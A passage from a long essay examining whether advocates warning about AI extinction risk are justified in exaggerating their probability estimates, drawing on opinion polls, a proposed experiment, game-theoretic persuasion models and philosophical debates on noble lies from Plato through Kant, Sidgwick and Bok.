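Polls about extinction vary even more. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll that ended in early June 2026, in which only 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. Public opinion probably didn't change that much in eight months.

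Comparisons are safer when the wording stays the same. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. About a year later, a survey with the same wording found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov then recorded an increase during 2025, well before Coxon resigned. The question is also a little ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still be "concerned" about it because it would be so bad.

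The overall figure also averages over a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If three years of warnings caused the rise, they raised concern among liberals but not conservatives. But liberals may have grown warier of AI because they dislike AI companies or the president who supports them. The comparison covers three years, so it can't show what happened in one month.

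Worry about AI in general was also growing before September. Gallup (2026) found that the proportion who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39%, about where it was in 2023. In March, Quinnipiac University described Americans' views of AI as souring. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that jobs were a major concern in a June survey. The rising concern reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), published in late September, could have continued an earlier trend.

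The public was also hearing other AI news that month. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, that President Trump was resisting one, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. To separate Coxon's effect from that of other news, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before and after 8 September and compare those who heard about him with similar people who didn't. Even that comparison would be difficult, because people who follow AI news differ from people who avoid it.

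One poll series measures whether people think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who included AI or something like it rose from 7% in early 2023 to 12% by the middle of that year. Warnings may have caused the increase, but so may ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

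Awareness of AI risk hasn't yet made it a political priority for most voters. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Although 27% thought extinction likely, nearly all of them, a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. An advocate who raised that 27% to 40% by exaggerating might therefore gain very few votes for a bill.

### The missing trial

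Nobody appears to have run an experiment on exaggerating AI risk. Such an experiment would need an accurate warning, an inflated one, and a later stage at which some participants learn the truth. It should also record what participants do.

Suppose researchers recruit a real advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and records that estimate in advance. She films two versions of the same five-minute warning, identical except for the probability she gives. Both explain what viewers can do and why it might help. The researchers then randomly assign people to five groups.

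| Group | First message | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated video | Unrelated article |
| Accurate | "The chance is 10%" | Unrelated article |
| Accurate, then criticised | "The chance is 10%" | Article saying that many experts give lower figures |
| Inflated | "The chance is 50%" | Unrelated article |
| Inflated, then exposed | "The chance is 50%" | Article revealing that she privately believed 10% |

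The group that sees ordinary criticism is essential because honest advocates have critics too. Without that group, the researchers might attribute to the lie a loss of support that any hostile article would have caused.

After each stage, people could write to their representative or give part of their participation payment to an AI safety charity. Three months later, they would hear an accurate warning from a different advocate and have the same choices. If the exposed group responded less to the second advocate than the criticised group did, the first advocate's lie would have damaged the second's credibility.

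The trial would have to be large because few people write letters. If 5% of one group wrote, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.5% in another. Five groups would require about 19,000 people in total. If 30% dropped out, the trial would have to start with about 27,000, which is less than half the size of the climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues.

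An ethics committee might object to showing thousands of people a false estimate of a real danger, and to sending politicians letters prompted by it. The researchers could hold the letters until the end of the study, tell everyone the truth, and then post only the letters people still want to send. They could also avoid lying by recruiting two advocates, one who sincerely puts the risk at 10% and one who sincerely puts it at 50%, and having the same actor read both warnings. That would show whether the higher estimate persuades more people, but not what happens when people discover a lie.

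With the full trial, an advocate could work out whether exaggerating would bring in more letters. Suppose that, compared with an accurate warning that meets ordinary criticism, the inflated warning produces 2 more letters per 100 people if nobody exposes it and 4 fewer if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is p, exaggerating produces more letters on average only if 2 × (1 − p) is greater than 4 × p, which means that p must be below one in three. The true threshold would probably be lower, because in the trial only the people who heard the inflated warning learn that it was a lie, while in real life newspapers would also tell people who had never heard of the advocate.

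## What is the strongest case for exaggerating, and does it hold?

Nobody has run a trial measuring the effects of exaggerating the danger from AI, so an advocate tempted to exaggerate has to estimate them herself. Her most obvious argument for doing so is that so many lives are at stake. Other arguments come from game theory, the mathematics of how people act when each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

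### High stakes

Suppose an advocate is campaigning for a law that would cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%. With 8 billion people alive, raising the law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points would save 0.05 × 0.02 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation. If she could gain those 5 points by claiming the risk is 50% instead of 10%, refusing to lie might look self-indulgent.

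But she will need people to believe her again. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody exposes the exaggeration, and that exposure lowers the chance of action by 10 percentage points after each of her next three warnings. She then expects to lose 0.3 × 3 × 10, or 9 points, to gain 5. If each later warning concerns an equally valuable law, exaggerating loses 6.4 million lives in expectation.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the 5 points and the 9 points equally. High stakes can make preventing extinction more important than avoiding a lie, but whether lying would help prevent it depends on the other assumptions. Changing any one of them far enough reverses the result.

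| Assumption | In the example | Exaggerating pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain now | 5 points | More than 9 points |
| Chance of exposure | 30% | Below about 17% |
| Loss on each later warning | 10 points | Below about 5.6 points |
| Number of later warnings | 3 | 1 or none |
| Value of acting now, compared with acting on a later warning | Equal | More than 1.8 times as great |

These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence about the size of the gain. By the earlier odds-ratio conversion, a rise from 20% to 25% in the chance that someone acts is an effect size d of about 0.16. Experiments comparing high fear with moderate fear found no gain on average, but their confidence interval extended to 0.24, so a gain of 5 points is possible. A gain of 9 points, from 20% to 29%, would require a d of about 0.27, just outside the interval. This is only a rough guide, because persuading individuals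 to act isn't the same as passing a law.

Exposure is more likely than a lone advocate might think. Anthony Fauci's email about masks and Matt Hancock's messages about frightening people both became public within three years of being sent. If ten colleagues know that a campaign has inflated its figure, and each has a 4% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. Exposure may also damage the credibility of other advocates who didn't exaggerate.

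This calculation treats the warnings as chances to win four separate laws, which may be unfair to the exaggerator. Suppose instead that one law is enough and each honest warning has a 20% chance of producing it. Four honest warnings would then have a 59% chance of success. Exaggerating the first would raise its chance to 25%, but if she were exposed, the chance for each of the others would fall to 10%. Taking the risk of exposure into account, her overall chance of success would be 57%, so exaggerating still lowers her chances, though by much less.

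The case for exaggerating is strongest when there will be no later warnings. An advocate who expects humans to lose control of AI next year may think this is her last chance to warn people, in which case only the 5-point gain counts. But if she is wrong about the date, she will have to explain herself to the same politicians a year later. Even if she is right and wins her law, its supporters will need credibility to defend it against amendments and get it enforced. She also has less reason to exaggerate than most advocates, because her actual beliefs are already terrifying.

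### Audiences that discount

An advocate might say that exaggerating only cancels out her listeners' distrust, as in the earlier example of saying 50% so that listeners hear 10%.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows how this could happen. In the model, a speaker knows a number and wants the listener to think it is higher. Lying hurts the speaker, for example through a penalty or a bad conscience, and each further step from the truth hurts more than the last. The speaker almost always claims more than the truth. The listener expects this and adjusts, so the speaker doesn't systematically fool anyone. But the speaker can't simply stop exaggerating, because a listener who expects exaggeration would take the true number to mean a lower one.

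Suppose every advocate adds 40 percentage points to her actual estimate of the risk, up to a maximum of 100%, and suspicious listeners know this.

| What she believes | What she says | What a suspicious listener concludes | What a trusting listener concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 60% | 100% | Somewhere from 60% to 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | Somewhere from 60% to 100% | 100% |
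| 10%, and she is honest | 10% | About zero | 10% |

Suspicious listeners will dismiss the honest advocate in the last row when she says 10%. But if she starts saying 50%, she gives them another reason to subtract 40 points from what the next advocate says. If they become more suspicious and subtract 50, advocates who believe 10% will have to say 60%. No one can say more than 100%, so even with a 40-point discount, advocates who believe 60% and those who believe 90% would both say 100%. Listeners couldn't tell them apart, and would lose information when the danger is greatest. Speakers in Kartik's model also bunch together at the top of the scale.

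*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses an audience in which some people decode the inflated message and others believe it literally. The trusting listeners fare worst, but a speaker who cares only about the average response can get exactly the average she wants. This is a better argument for exaggerating than the claim that it cancels out distrust, because it works even though the suspicious listeners aren't fooled.

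Suppose the advocate believes 10% but wants her audience's average belief to be 20%. If half of them are trusting, she can say 30%. The suspicious half work out that she means 10%, the trusting half believe 30%, and the average is 20%. If only a fifth are trusting, she has to say 60%. If only a tenth are, she would have to say 110%, which is impossible. Kartik and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a scale with no upper limit, such as a share price, and they say that their results depend critically on this assumption. Even when the method works, she has to mislead the people who trust her, and she has to exaggerate more when there are fewer of them.

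Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) report in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. In one experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, some of 147 students examined jars of coins and suggested values to others, who saw each jar for only about ten seconds. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the others guessed accurately suggested an average of $16.48. Those who earned more when the others guessed high suggested $20.16 if the others didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if they did.

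Cain offers two explanations for the last increase. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was fair once the people they advised knew about the incentive. Or, as in the discounting argument, they may have expected those people to discount their advice and responded by "yelling even louder".

In another experiment, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. Some first saw a suggested answer of 422 million and others saw 141 million. The suggestions pulled their answers up or down, and telling students that a suggestion came from someone trying to push them in that direction made no significant difference.

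These results undermine the advocate's excuse. If people discount too little and she says 50%, expecting them to discount it to 10%, they will end up believing the risk is above 10%. The results are also some evidence that exaggeration works, but nobody in either experiment argued for a lower number, as opponents of AI regulation would.

An honest advocate can respond to suspicious listeners without exaggerating. In Kartik's model, speakers inflate their claims less when they stand to lose more by lying, and almost stop when they stand to lose a great deal. The advocate can give herself more to lose by publishing her estimate with a date, explaining how she reached it and giving the same figure to every audience. Anyone could then catch her if she inflated it, so listeners have a reason to take her 10% literally.

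### Countries that would rather not join

Under a climate agreement, each country pays for its own emission cuts but every country benefits from them, so each would prefer to stay out and let others pay. Any AI treaty might have the same problem. If too few countries join for this reason, making the danger look greater might persuade some of the others to join.

*Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements* (Hong and Zhao, 2014) models how exaggeration can help. In the model, a media organisation or environmental group knows whether climate damage will be moderate or huge, but governments don't. When the damage will be moderate, the informer sometimes exaggerates it. Governments become too pessimistic, more of them join a climate agreement, and the world is better off. This is the *ex post* benefit, meaning the benefit in a case where the damage was in fact moderate.

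Governments in the model also know that the informer has a reason to exaggerate, so when the damage really is huge, they don't fully believe the warning. Fewer of them join than would have if the informer were always honest. Hong and Zhao find that exaggerating could either help or harm, judged before anyone knows which case will arise.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 100 environmental problems, of which 20 are huge and 80 are moderate. An honest informer calls only the 20 huge, and governments believe every warning. A less honest informer also calls 40 of the moderate problems huge. Governments know that only a third of these 60 warnings are true but can't tell which, so they give each one a one-third chance of being true. If countries join in proportion to their belief, the 60 warnings bring in the same total number of members as the 20 fully believed ones. But some of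 those members have moved from huge problems to moderate ones, where they do less good. Exaggeration could help overall only if a warning given a one-third chance brought in more than a third as many members as a fully believed one.

Some commentators reported only the benefit. The magazine Townhall ran the headline "Academics 'Prove' It's Okay To Lie About Climate Change". Hong and Zhao replied in *Media bias and the climate issue* (2014) that explaining why the media exaggerate doesn't justify lying. They suspected that most of the journalists hadn't read the paper.

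The economist Jayson Lusk raised more serious objections in *Information manipulation a good idea?*. He asked how anyone could know that exaggeration would produce the right amount of action, instead of diverting money from better uses, and what happens when people find out. In an email partly reproduced in Lusk's *Information manipulation revisited*, Hong and Zhao replied that their model already includes the loss of credibility, which is why they call the overall effect ambiguous. This answers Lusk's second question better than his first. An advocate who exaggerates to get a treaty signed has to know how strict the treaty should be, and the governments she has misled can't help her work that out.

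In a later model, a scientific body has less room to be dishonest and gains less from it. Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, assume that the body can withhold results but can't invent them, because outsiders would catch it. It always announces damage estimates above a certain threshold and withholds those below it. As it becomes better informed, it stops withholding the low estimates, because governments that know it has an estimate will take silence to mean the estimate is low, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

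Fear might also have the opposite effect on an AI treaty. A country that believes climate damage will be huge has no reason to want more of it, but a government told that superintelligence is three years away may decide to build it first. None of these climate models includes that possibility.

### How many false alarms can a speaker afford?

Countries' willingness to join may not rise in proportion to their belief in the danger. A legislature either passes a law or doesn't, and it may need to be fairly sure of a danger before it acts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can exploit such a threshold even if the audience is perfectly rational and knows what the speaker is doing.

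In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. The judge knows how the investigation works, but each incriminated defendant is still 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60.

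Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is highly dangerous, and that the public will support restrictions once it thinks the chance is at least 50%. The table shows what would happen with 100 such systems if the speaker knew which 20 were dangerous and the public knew how often she raised false alarms.

| When the speaker warns | Warnings | Chance that a warning is true | Systems the public restricts |
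|---|---|---|---|
| Only when danger is high | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Also for a quarter of the safer systems | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| Also for half of the safer systems | 60 | 33% | 0 |
| Always | 100 | 20% | 0 |

A speaker who also warns about a quarter of the safer systems gets action in 40% of cases instead of 20%. But one more false alarm would lower the chance that a warning is true to 20 in 41, or 49%, and the public would then ignore every warning.

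The advocate therefore has to commit to the rule in advance. If she can't, and always wants restrictions, she will be tempted to warn about every system. The public knows this, so they learn nothing from her warning and their estimate stays at 20%. She gets no action, even on the 20 dangerous systems, and would have done better by being reliably honest. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so 40% is also the most that an advocate who can't commit could get.

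Some speakers can commit in advance to what they will disclose. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention American prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers, who have to register a trial before they enrol patients. For AI, an independent evaluator could publish a safety test and its pass mark before running it, then publish every result. A campaigner who decides what to say before each interview can't make that kind of commitment.

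A speaker who follows the rule isn't exaggerating anyway. In the model, she can't distort or conceal the result once she has it, and everyone knows that a warning means a 50% chance of danger. Her warning is like a sensitive smoke alarm going off. She would be exaggerating if she told people that a warning meant certain danger, but then the model would no longer apply.

The public also gains little from the arrangement. A 50% threshold implies that needless restrictions are as bad as missed dangers, so we can judge the outcome by counting correct decisions. The public decides correctly on 80 of the 100 systems, the same number as if it never restricted anything. With an honest speaker, it would decide correctly on all 100.

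Most AI risk advocates would reply that missing a catastrophe is far worse than restricting a safe system. If so, they disagree with the 50% threshold, and they can say so without exaggerating the danger. People who decided that a 20% chance was enough to justify acting would do so without hearing any false alarms.

### Exaggerating smaller harms

An advocate could exaggerate AI's present harms instead of the chance of extinction. People who already blame AI for deepfakes and biased algorithms may find it easier to believe that a more powerful AI could do something worse. Scott Alexander raised this idea in his January 2020 Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

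Alexander admired the book for making superintelligence sound normal, but was uneasy about a chapter on how people misuse AI. The chapter covers surveillance, drones, deepfakes, algorithmic bias and job losses, and Alexander thought the evidence for several of these harms was weak. He wrote that only a careful reader would notice that Russell knew about most of the objections. The chapter would then be selective emphasis at most, and Alexander also considered an innocent explanation, that Russell was retracing how he had come to worry about AI. One reader who had talked to Russell thought this explanation was mostly right.

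Alexander worried that advocates who fell for every panic about AI might "cry wolf one too many times and lose our credibility before crunch time", but then replied, "Haha, as if our society actually punished people for being wrong". He listed people who he thought had kept their status after serious mistakes, including those who said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He concluded, "So probably this is a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", though he still felt an "ick" reaction to it. Quoting the conclusion as advice without that reaction would give an incomplete account of his view.

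If Alexander is right that nobody is penalized for being wrong, the loss on later warnings in the expected-value calculation falls from 10 points to zero, and exaggerating comes out 5 points ahead. His examples suggest that some campaigners overestimate the penalty. But most of the examples come from partisan arguments, in which the people who were wrong had allies who wanted to keep believing them. An AI risk advocate who needs votes from both parties can't count on that. And in the experiments on false alarms and overconfident vaccine announcements, people did lose some trust in a source that turned out to be wrong.

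Exaggerating present harms is risky because people can check them. Alexander makes this point with the weather. He thought it more likely that runaway global warming would boil the world in a hundred years than that San Francisco, with a forecast high of 59 degrees, would reach 75 the next day. By the same reasoning, an advocate who inflates the number of jobs AI destroyed last year may lose credibility sooner than one who inflates the chance of extinction by 2100.

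She might also get the wrong laws passed. Politicians frightened of deepfakes will pass laws about deepfakes, which would do little to stop an AI system that its makers can't control. The American AIDS campaign had a similar result. Its warning was aimed at everyone, so money for testing was spent on people at low risk.

In the first comment under the review, Zack M. Davis urged Alexander to listen to the "ick". Alexander had been considering whether honesty would keep other people's trust. Davis argued that honesty also matters because other people can use accurate information. If advocates report the evidence that actually convinced them, listeners can combine it with what else they know and decide for themselves.

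Exaggeration can mislead decision-makers even if nobody discovers it. Suppose a minister asks three advisers for the chance of catastrophe, and they privately believe 3%, 10% and 20%. If all three answer honestly, the average is 11%. If the one who believes 10% says 50%, the average is about 24%, which is higher than any of them believes. The minister can't correct the error because she doesn't know which adviser exaggerated.

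## Can a lie told for the public's good be justified?

Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, knows that saying 30% would get a safety law passed, and is certain that nobody would find out. The practical objections to exaggerating would not apply, but the lie might still be wrong. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than two thousand years.

### Plato's noble lie

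The phrase "noble lie" comes from Book III of Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates describes an ideal city. He wants its citizens to believe that they grew up inside the earth, so they should defend the land as their mother and treat one another as brothers. He also wants them to believe that God mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. The story is supposed to make people loyal to the city and content with their place in it. It includes an invented threat, an oracle's prediction that the city will fall if someone of iron or bronze ever rules it.

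Some scholars think "lie" is too strong a translation, since the Greek word *pseudos* can also mean a fiction. Socrates hopes that the rulers will come to believe the story too, so it isn't simply a trick that one class plays on another.

Plato gives little support to advocates who exaggerate. Earlier in Book III, Socrates compares useful falsehoods to medicines, which only doctors should handle. Rulers may lie for the city's benefit, but a private citizen who lies to the rulers does something worse than a patient who misleads his doctor. An advocate who inflates her estimate at a government hearing is in that citizen's position. Plato also trusted his rulers to lie because they would have spent decades learning what is good for the city. No campaigner has had that education, and most people now doubt that any education could give someone the right to deceive everyone else.

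### Lying to the murderer and lying to his victim

In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who is chasing our friend and asks whether the friend is in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), accepted the conclusion that Constant found absurd. He argued that if you can't avoid answering yes or no, you must answer truthfully, however much harm results. A lie wrongs humanity in general even when it wrongs nobody in particular, because the liar does what he can to undermine trust in statements, on which all contracts depend. Kant also held the liar responsible for whatever follows. Suppose you tell a murderer that your friend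 is out, and your friend has slipped away without your knowing. The murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. If you had told the truth as you knew it, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

Few readers have agreed with Kant about the murderer. Timmermann (2025) traces the example back to Augustine and quotes Samuel Johnson, who would let you lie because you already have an obligation not to betray a man to a murderer. The philosopher Allen Wood has suggested that Kant overstated his view to have the right effect on his audience. Timmermann replies that this would make Kant guilty of lying about lying, since Kant thought that presenting something as certain when you are unsure of it is a lie. By that standard, an advocate who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity and leaves out the "probably" is lying, though Marsili would say she is only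 misleading people.

But even someone who would lie to the murderer needn't approve of exaggerating the danger from AI, because an advocate who triples her estimate is lying to the friend the murderer is chasing. It is as if the householder told the friend there were three murderers at the door, to make him hurry. The friend may then jump from an upstairs window and break his leg, when he might have bolted the door and waited for help if he had known there was only one. Constant's principle doesn't excuse this lie either, because people surely have a right to the truth about a danger to their own lives. The advocate also doesn't have to choose between a lie and a betrayal, since she can say "10%" and explain why a risk of that size is far too high.

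In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) looks for a way to permit, on Kant's own principles, lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. One of Kant's tests asks whether an act would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same position did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because lenders would stop believing such promises. Lying to the murderer passes, because he thinks you don't know he is a murderer and so doesn't expect you to lie. Tripling a risk estimate fails like the false promise, because if every advocate did it, listeners would divide the estimates by three.

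Korsgaard's second test, also from Kant, is whether the other person could agree to what you are doing to him. Nobody can agree to be deceived while he is being deceived, so every lie fails this test, including the lie to the murderer. Korsgaard concludes that morality needs special principles for dealing with evil people. An advocate might appeal to such principles if an AI company was deceiving the public about its safety tests, but the principles would at most permit her to lie to the company, not to voters, who have done nothing to lose their protection from being lied to.

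### Knowing the odds and deciding what to risk

People also tell benevolent lies to those who have done nothing wrong. Korsgaard's *What's Wrong With Lying?* compares two explanations of why we usually resent such lies. On a consequentialist view, which judges acts by their results, lying to someone for her own good usually fails because she knows best what is good for her. On a Kantian view, the decision is hers because it is her life, even if someone else would choose better.

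The first explanation gives voters weak protection, since an AI researcher may well know more about the danger than they do. The second protects them better, because knowing more about the chance of catastrophe gives her no special authority over how much money or freedom other people should give up to reduce it. By tripling the figure, she uses her expertise about the risk to make that decision for them.

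Korsgaard deliberately leaves out lies told to protect a third party, and an AI catastrophe would also kill children, foreigners and people who never had a chance to vote. A voter who dismisses a 10% risk is risking their lives as well as his own. Protecting them is a better defence of the lie than protecting him for his own good. But they would also miss out on any cures or wealth that a needless restriction delayed, and they didn't appoint the advocate to choose for them.

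### Acts that are right only in secret

As a utilitarian, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He saw that secrecy can affect how much happiness an act produces, so the same lie could be right if it stays secret but wrong if people discover it. If people learn that an advocate triples her estimates, for example, they will trust advocates less and others may copy her, but neither harm occurs if nobody finds out.

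Sidgwick applied this reasoning to his own conclusion. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, he says the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He also thought a utilitarian might reasonably want ordinary people to reject utilitarianism, because they would probably get bad results from its vague and complicated calculations.

Bernard Williams objected to what he called "Government House utilitarianism", in which a small group manages everyone else by principles it would not admit to them. The name refers to the official residences of British colonial governors. A few advocates would be doing the same thing if they privately agreed that the risk was 10% but decided to tell the public it was 30%.

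De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that if results determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. Anyone who accepts the premise will find the conclusion hard to deny. Williams's comparison makes the view sound arrogant, but a consequentialist can answer that an arrogant policy might still save the most lives.

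Other philosophers think a moral rule must be one that everyone could know about. Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends this requirement against de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Like them, he judges by results, but he applies the test to rules instead of single acts. He wants rules that parents could teach their children and that people could use to justify themselves to one another. "Triple the stated risk when it will help" could not serve as such a rule, because it works only on people who haven't heard of it.

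Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if its being true would give some people good enough reasons not to believe it. What those people morally ought to believe would then differ from what the evidence supports. An advocate who exaggerates accepts the same difference about a matter of fact, because her evidence supports a 10% risk but she thinks the public ought to believe it is 30%.

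People who defend secret lies also make their own honesty harder to prove. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that Singer now asks people to give roughly 10% of their income to charity and has never explained why he stopped demanding far more. Caplan suspects that Singer hides what utilitarianism really requires because the truth would put people off. Singer could have an innocent reason, since someone can honestly promote a modest target that many people will meet. But because he has argued that secret deception is sometimes right, he can't easily prove that he isn't practising it. An AI risk advocate who said publicly that high stakes justify lying would have the same problem every time she gave an estimate.

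Under strict consequentialism, then, the advocate in the opening example may be permitted, and perhaps obliged, to lie. That conclusion depends on the example's assumptions that nobody would find out and that the law would do good, both of which real advocates have to judge for themselves.

### Bok's test of publicity

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that liars are bad at judging whether their lies are justified. They count the good they hope to do, overlook the damage to trust and to their own habits, and tend to assume they won't be caught. She proposed a test of publicity, in which liars consider whether they could defend the lie openly to reasonable people, including those they mean to deceive. Consulting their own conscience or their colleagues, who probably share their assumptions, isn't enough.

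A lie can pass this test even if revealing it at the time would defeat its purpose. Drivers can accept a policy of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars are unmarked, and most people don't mind that their friends lied to them about a surprise party.

The advocate would have to tell her audience something like, "I believe the risk is 10%, but I told you 30% because I didn't think you would act on 10%." Listeners who think 10% is high enough to justify the law will answer that she had no need to lie, while those who don't will answer that she tricked them into supporting something they oppose. Only someone who agrees that 10% should have been enough, but admits he would have ignored it, might thank her. Such people exist, just as some people put off medical check-ups they know they need. But she can't tell how many of them there are, and she lied to everyone else as well.

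Medicine shows how well-meaning people can overrate their reasons for withholding the truth. Moore (2018) describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of the doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this. Moore argues that experts often distrust the public, which gets less attention than the public's distrust of experts. An advocate who assumes that millions of strangers would dismiss an honest estimate of 10% has even less basis for that belief than the doctors had for theirs, since the doctors at least knew their patients.

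### Decisions that belong to voters

Exaggeration also interferes with democracy, because voters have to weigh a danger against the cost of reducing it. Suppose a voter would pay $100 a year for each percentage point cut from the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a proposed law would halve that chance. The law is worth $500 a year to him if he believes the chance is 10% (a cut of 5 points), and $1,500 if he believes it is 30% (a cut of 15 points).

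| What the law would cost him each year | His vote if he hears 10% | His vote if he hears 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | For | For |
| $1,000 | Against | For |
| $2,000 | Against | Against |

The lie changes his vote only in the middle row, where the law costs more than it is worth to him at the advocate's honest estimate. So if he reasons well, the lie makes a difference only when it gets him to support a law he would reject if he knew what she knows.

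In *Democratic Alarmism*, Pearson (2025) examines whether political leaders can ever exaggerate a threat without violating the principle that citizens govern themselves. He quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who calls fearmongering "antidemocratic at its core" but thinks leaders sometimes need it because people are slow to notice distant dangers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, by contrast, sees no objection in principle to a government using worst-case scenarios or dramatic images, provided the risk is serious and citizens can vote the government out.

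Elections are a weak check on exaggeration. Pearson notes that leaders hide it, and that voters who discover it usually do so long after those leaders have left office. The sociologist Anthony Giddens observed that a warning that prevented a disaster can look needless afterwards. Voters may therefore punish leaders whose warnings were accurate. AI risk advocates are even harder to hold to account, since most of them hold no elected office.

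Pearson proposes getting consent beforehand from a random sample of citizens, because if all voters agreed to a particular exaggeration, they would know not to believe it. A government could brief these citizens on the danger under confidentiality agreements and ask how much exaggeration, if any, they would accept. Other assemblies could meet regularly to write general guidelines, and the public would know that these consultations took place.

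This is an ingenious answer to the charge that a few people are deciding for everyone, but it has serious drawbacks. If 100 citizens each had a 1% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. If people knew that their government sometimes had permission to exaggerate, they might discount its honest warnings too. Pearson accepts that some tension with democracy would remain. The proposal also requires a government to organise it, so a campaigner who inflates her own estimate can't claim this kind of consent.

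### Frightening people without deceiving them

Unlike the voter in the table, real people rarely find it easy to turn probabilities into dollars. One common mistake is what Sunstein calls probability neglect, in which people who hear about a horrifying but very unlikely event, such as a plane crash, tend to focus on the horror. But they often underreact to a severe and likely danger if it is far off, such as disease caused by a poor diet. If someone reacts to an honest estimate of 10% only as strongly as he should react to 2%, an advocate might argue that telling him 30% would bring his reaction closer to the right level.

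That is a reason to make the danger easier to feel, which she can do without changing the number. According to Pearson, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1989 that smokers who can recite the statistics may still not understand them, and need to grasp the danger in their guts. On this view, fear can help people make their own choices. A film of a man struggling to breathe can help a smoker understand emphysema in a way that a percentage can't.

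The public health scholars Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild have defended frightening campaigns on similar grounds. Many AIDS activists had argued that fear always backfires and stigmatises the sick, and by the early 2000s bioethicists tended to reject fear campaigns altogether. Bayer and Fairchild think public health should give more weight to the well-being of the whole population, and that this can justify making people feel a risk as well as know about it. They add that officials must consider the burden on vulnerable groups. Advertisements meant to frighten people about smoking, for example, may also shame smokers.

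This defends fear that helps people understand a real risk, so it doesn't support inflating one. An ethically justified campaign can also be unwise. Fairchild and Bayer (2021, *In Public Health's Response to Covid, Fear Tactics Are a Misstep*) advised against frightening Americans about COVID-19 because people might dismiss the messages as more political manipulation. They wanted consistent, credible scientific information from the national government.

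Some writers defend a little exaggeration. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would allow a politician to call an approaching hurricane a "monster storm" to get people to leave. Pearson treats this as a moderate deception, but if the hurricane is enormous, "monster" is an ordinary figure of speech and gives nobody a false belief. Doubling the forecast wind speed would. Sunstein's worst-case scenarios fall between these two cases. An advocate who describes human extinction in detail says nothing untrue, but she is using selective emphasis if she hopes people will forget that she considers it unlikely.

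Pearson also objects to extreme fear, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. Someone who has to choose one option or die isn't choosing freely, and talk of a threat to everyone's existence can drive every other concern, including poverty and justice, out of politics. This objection would count against honest extinction warnings too. But a speaker who describes the danger accurately is only telling people about something that has already narrowed their options, whereas a speaker who made up two-thirds of it has narrowed their options herself.

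### Honesty in science

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, goes further than the defenders of fear appeals. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses climate science as an example to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

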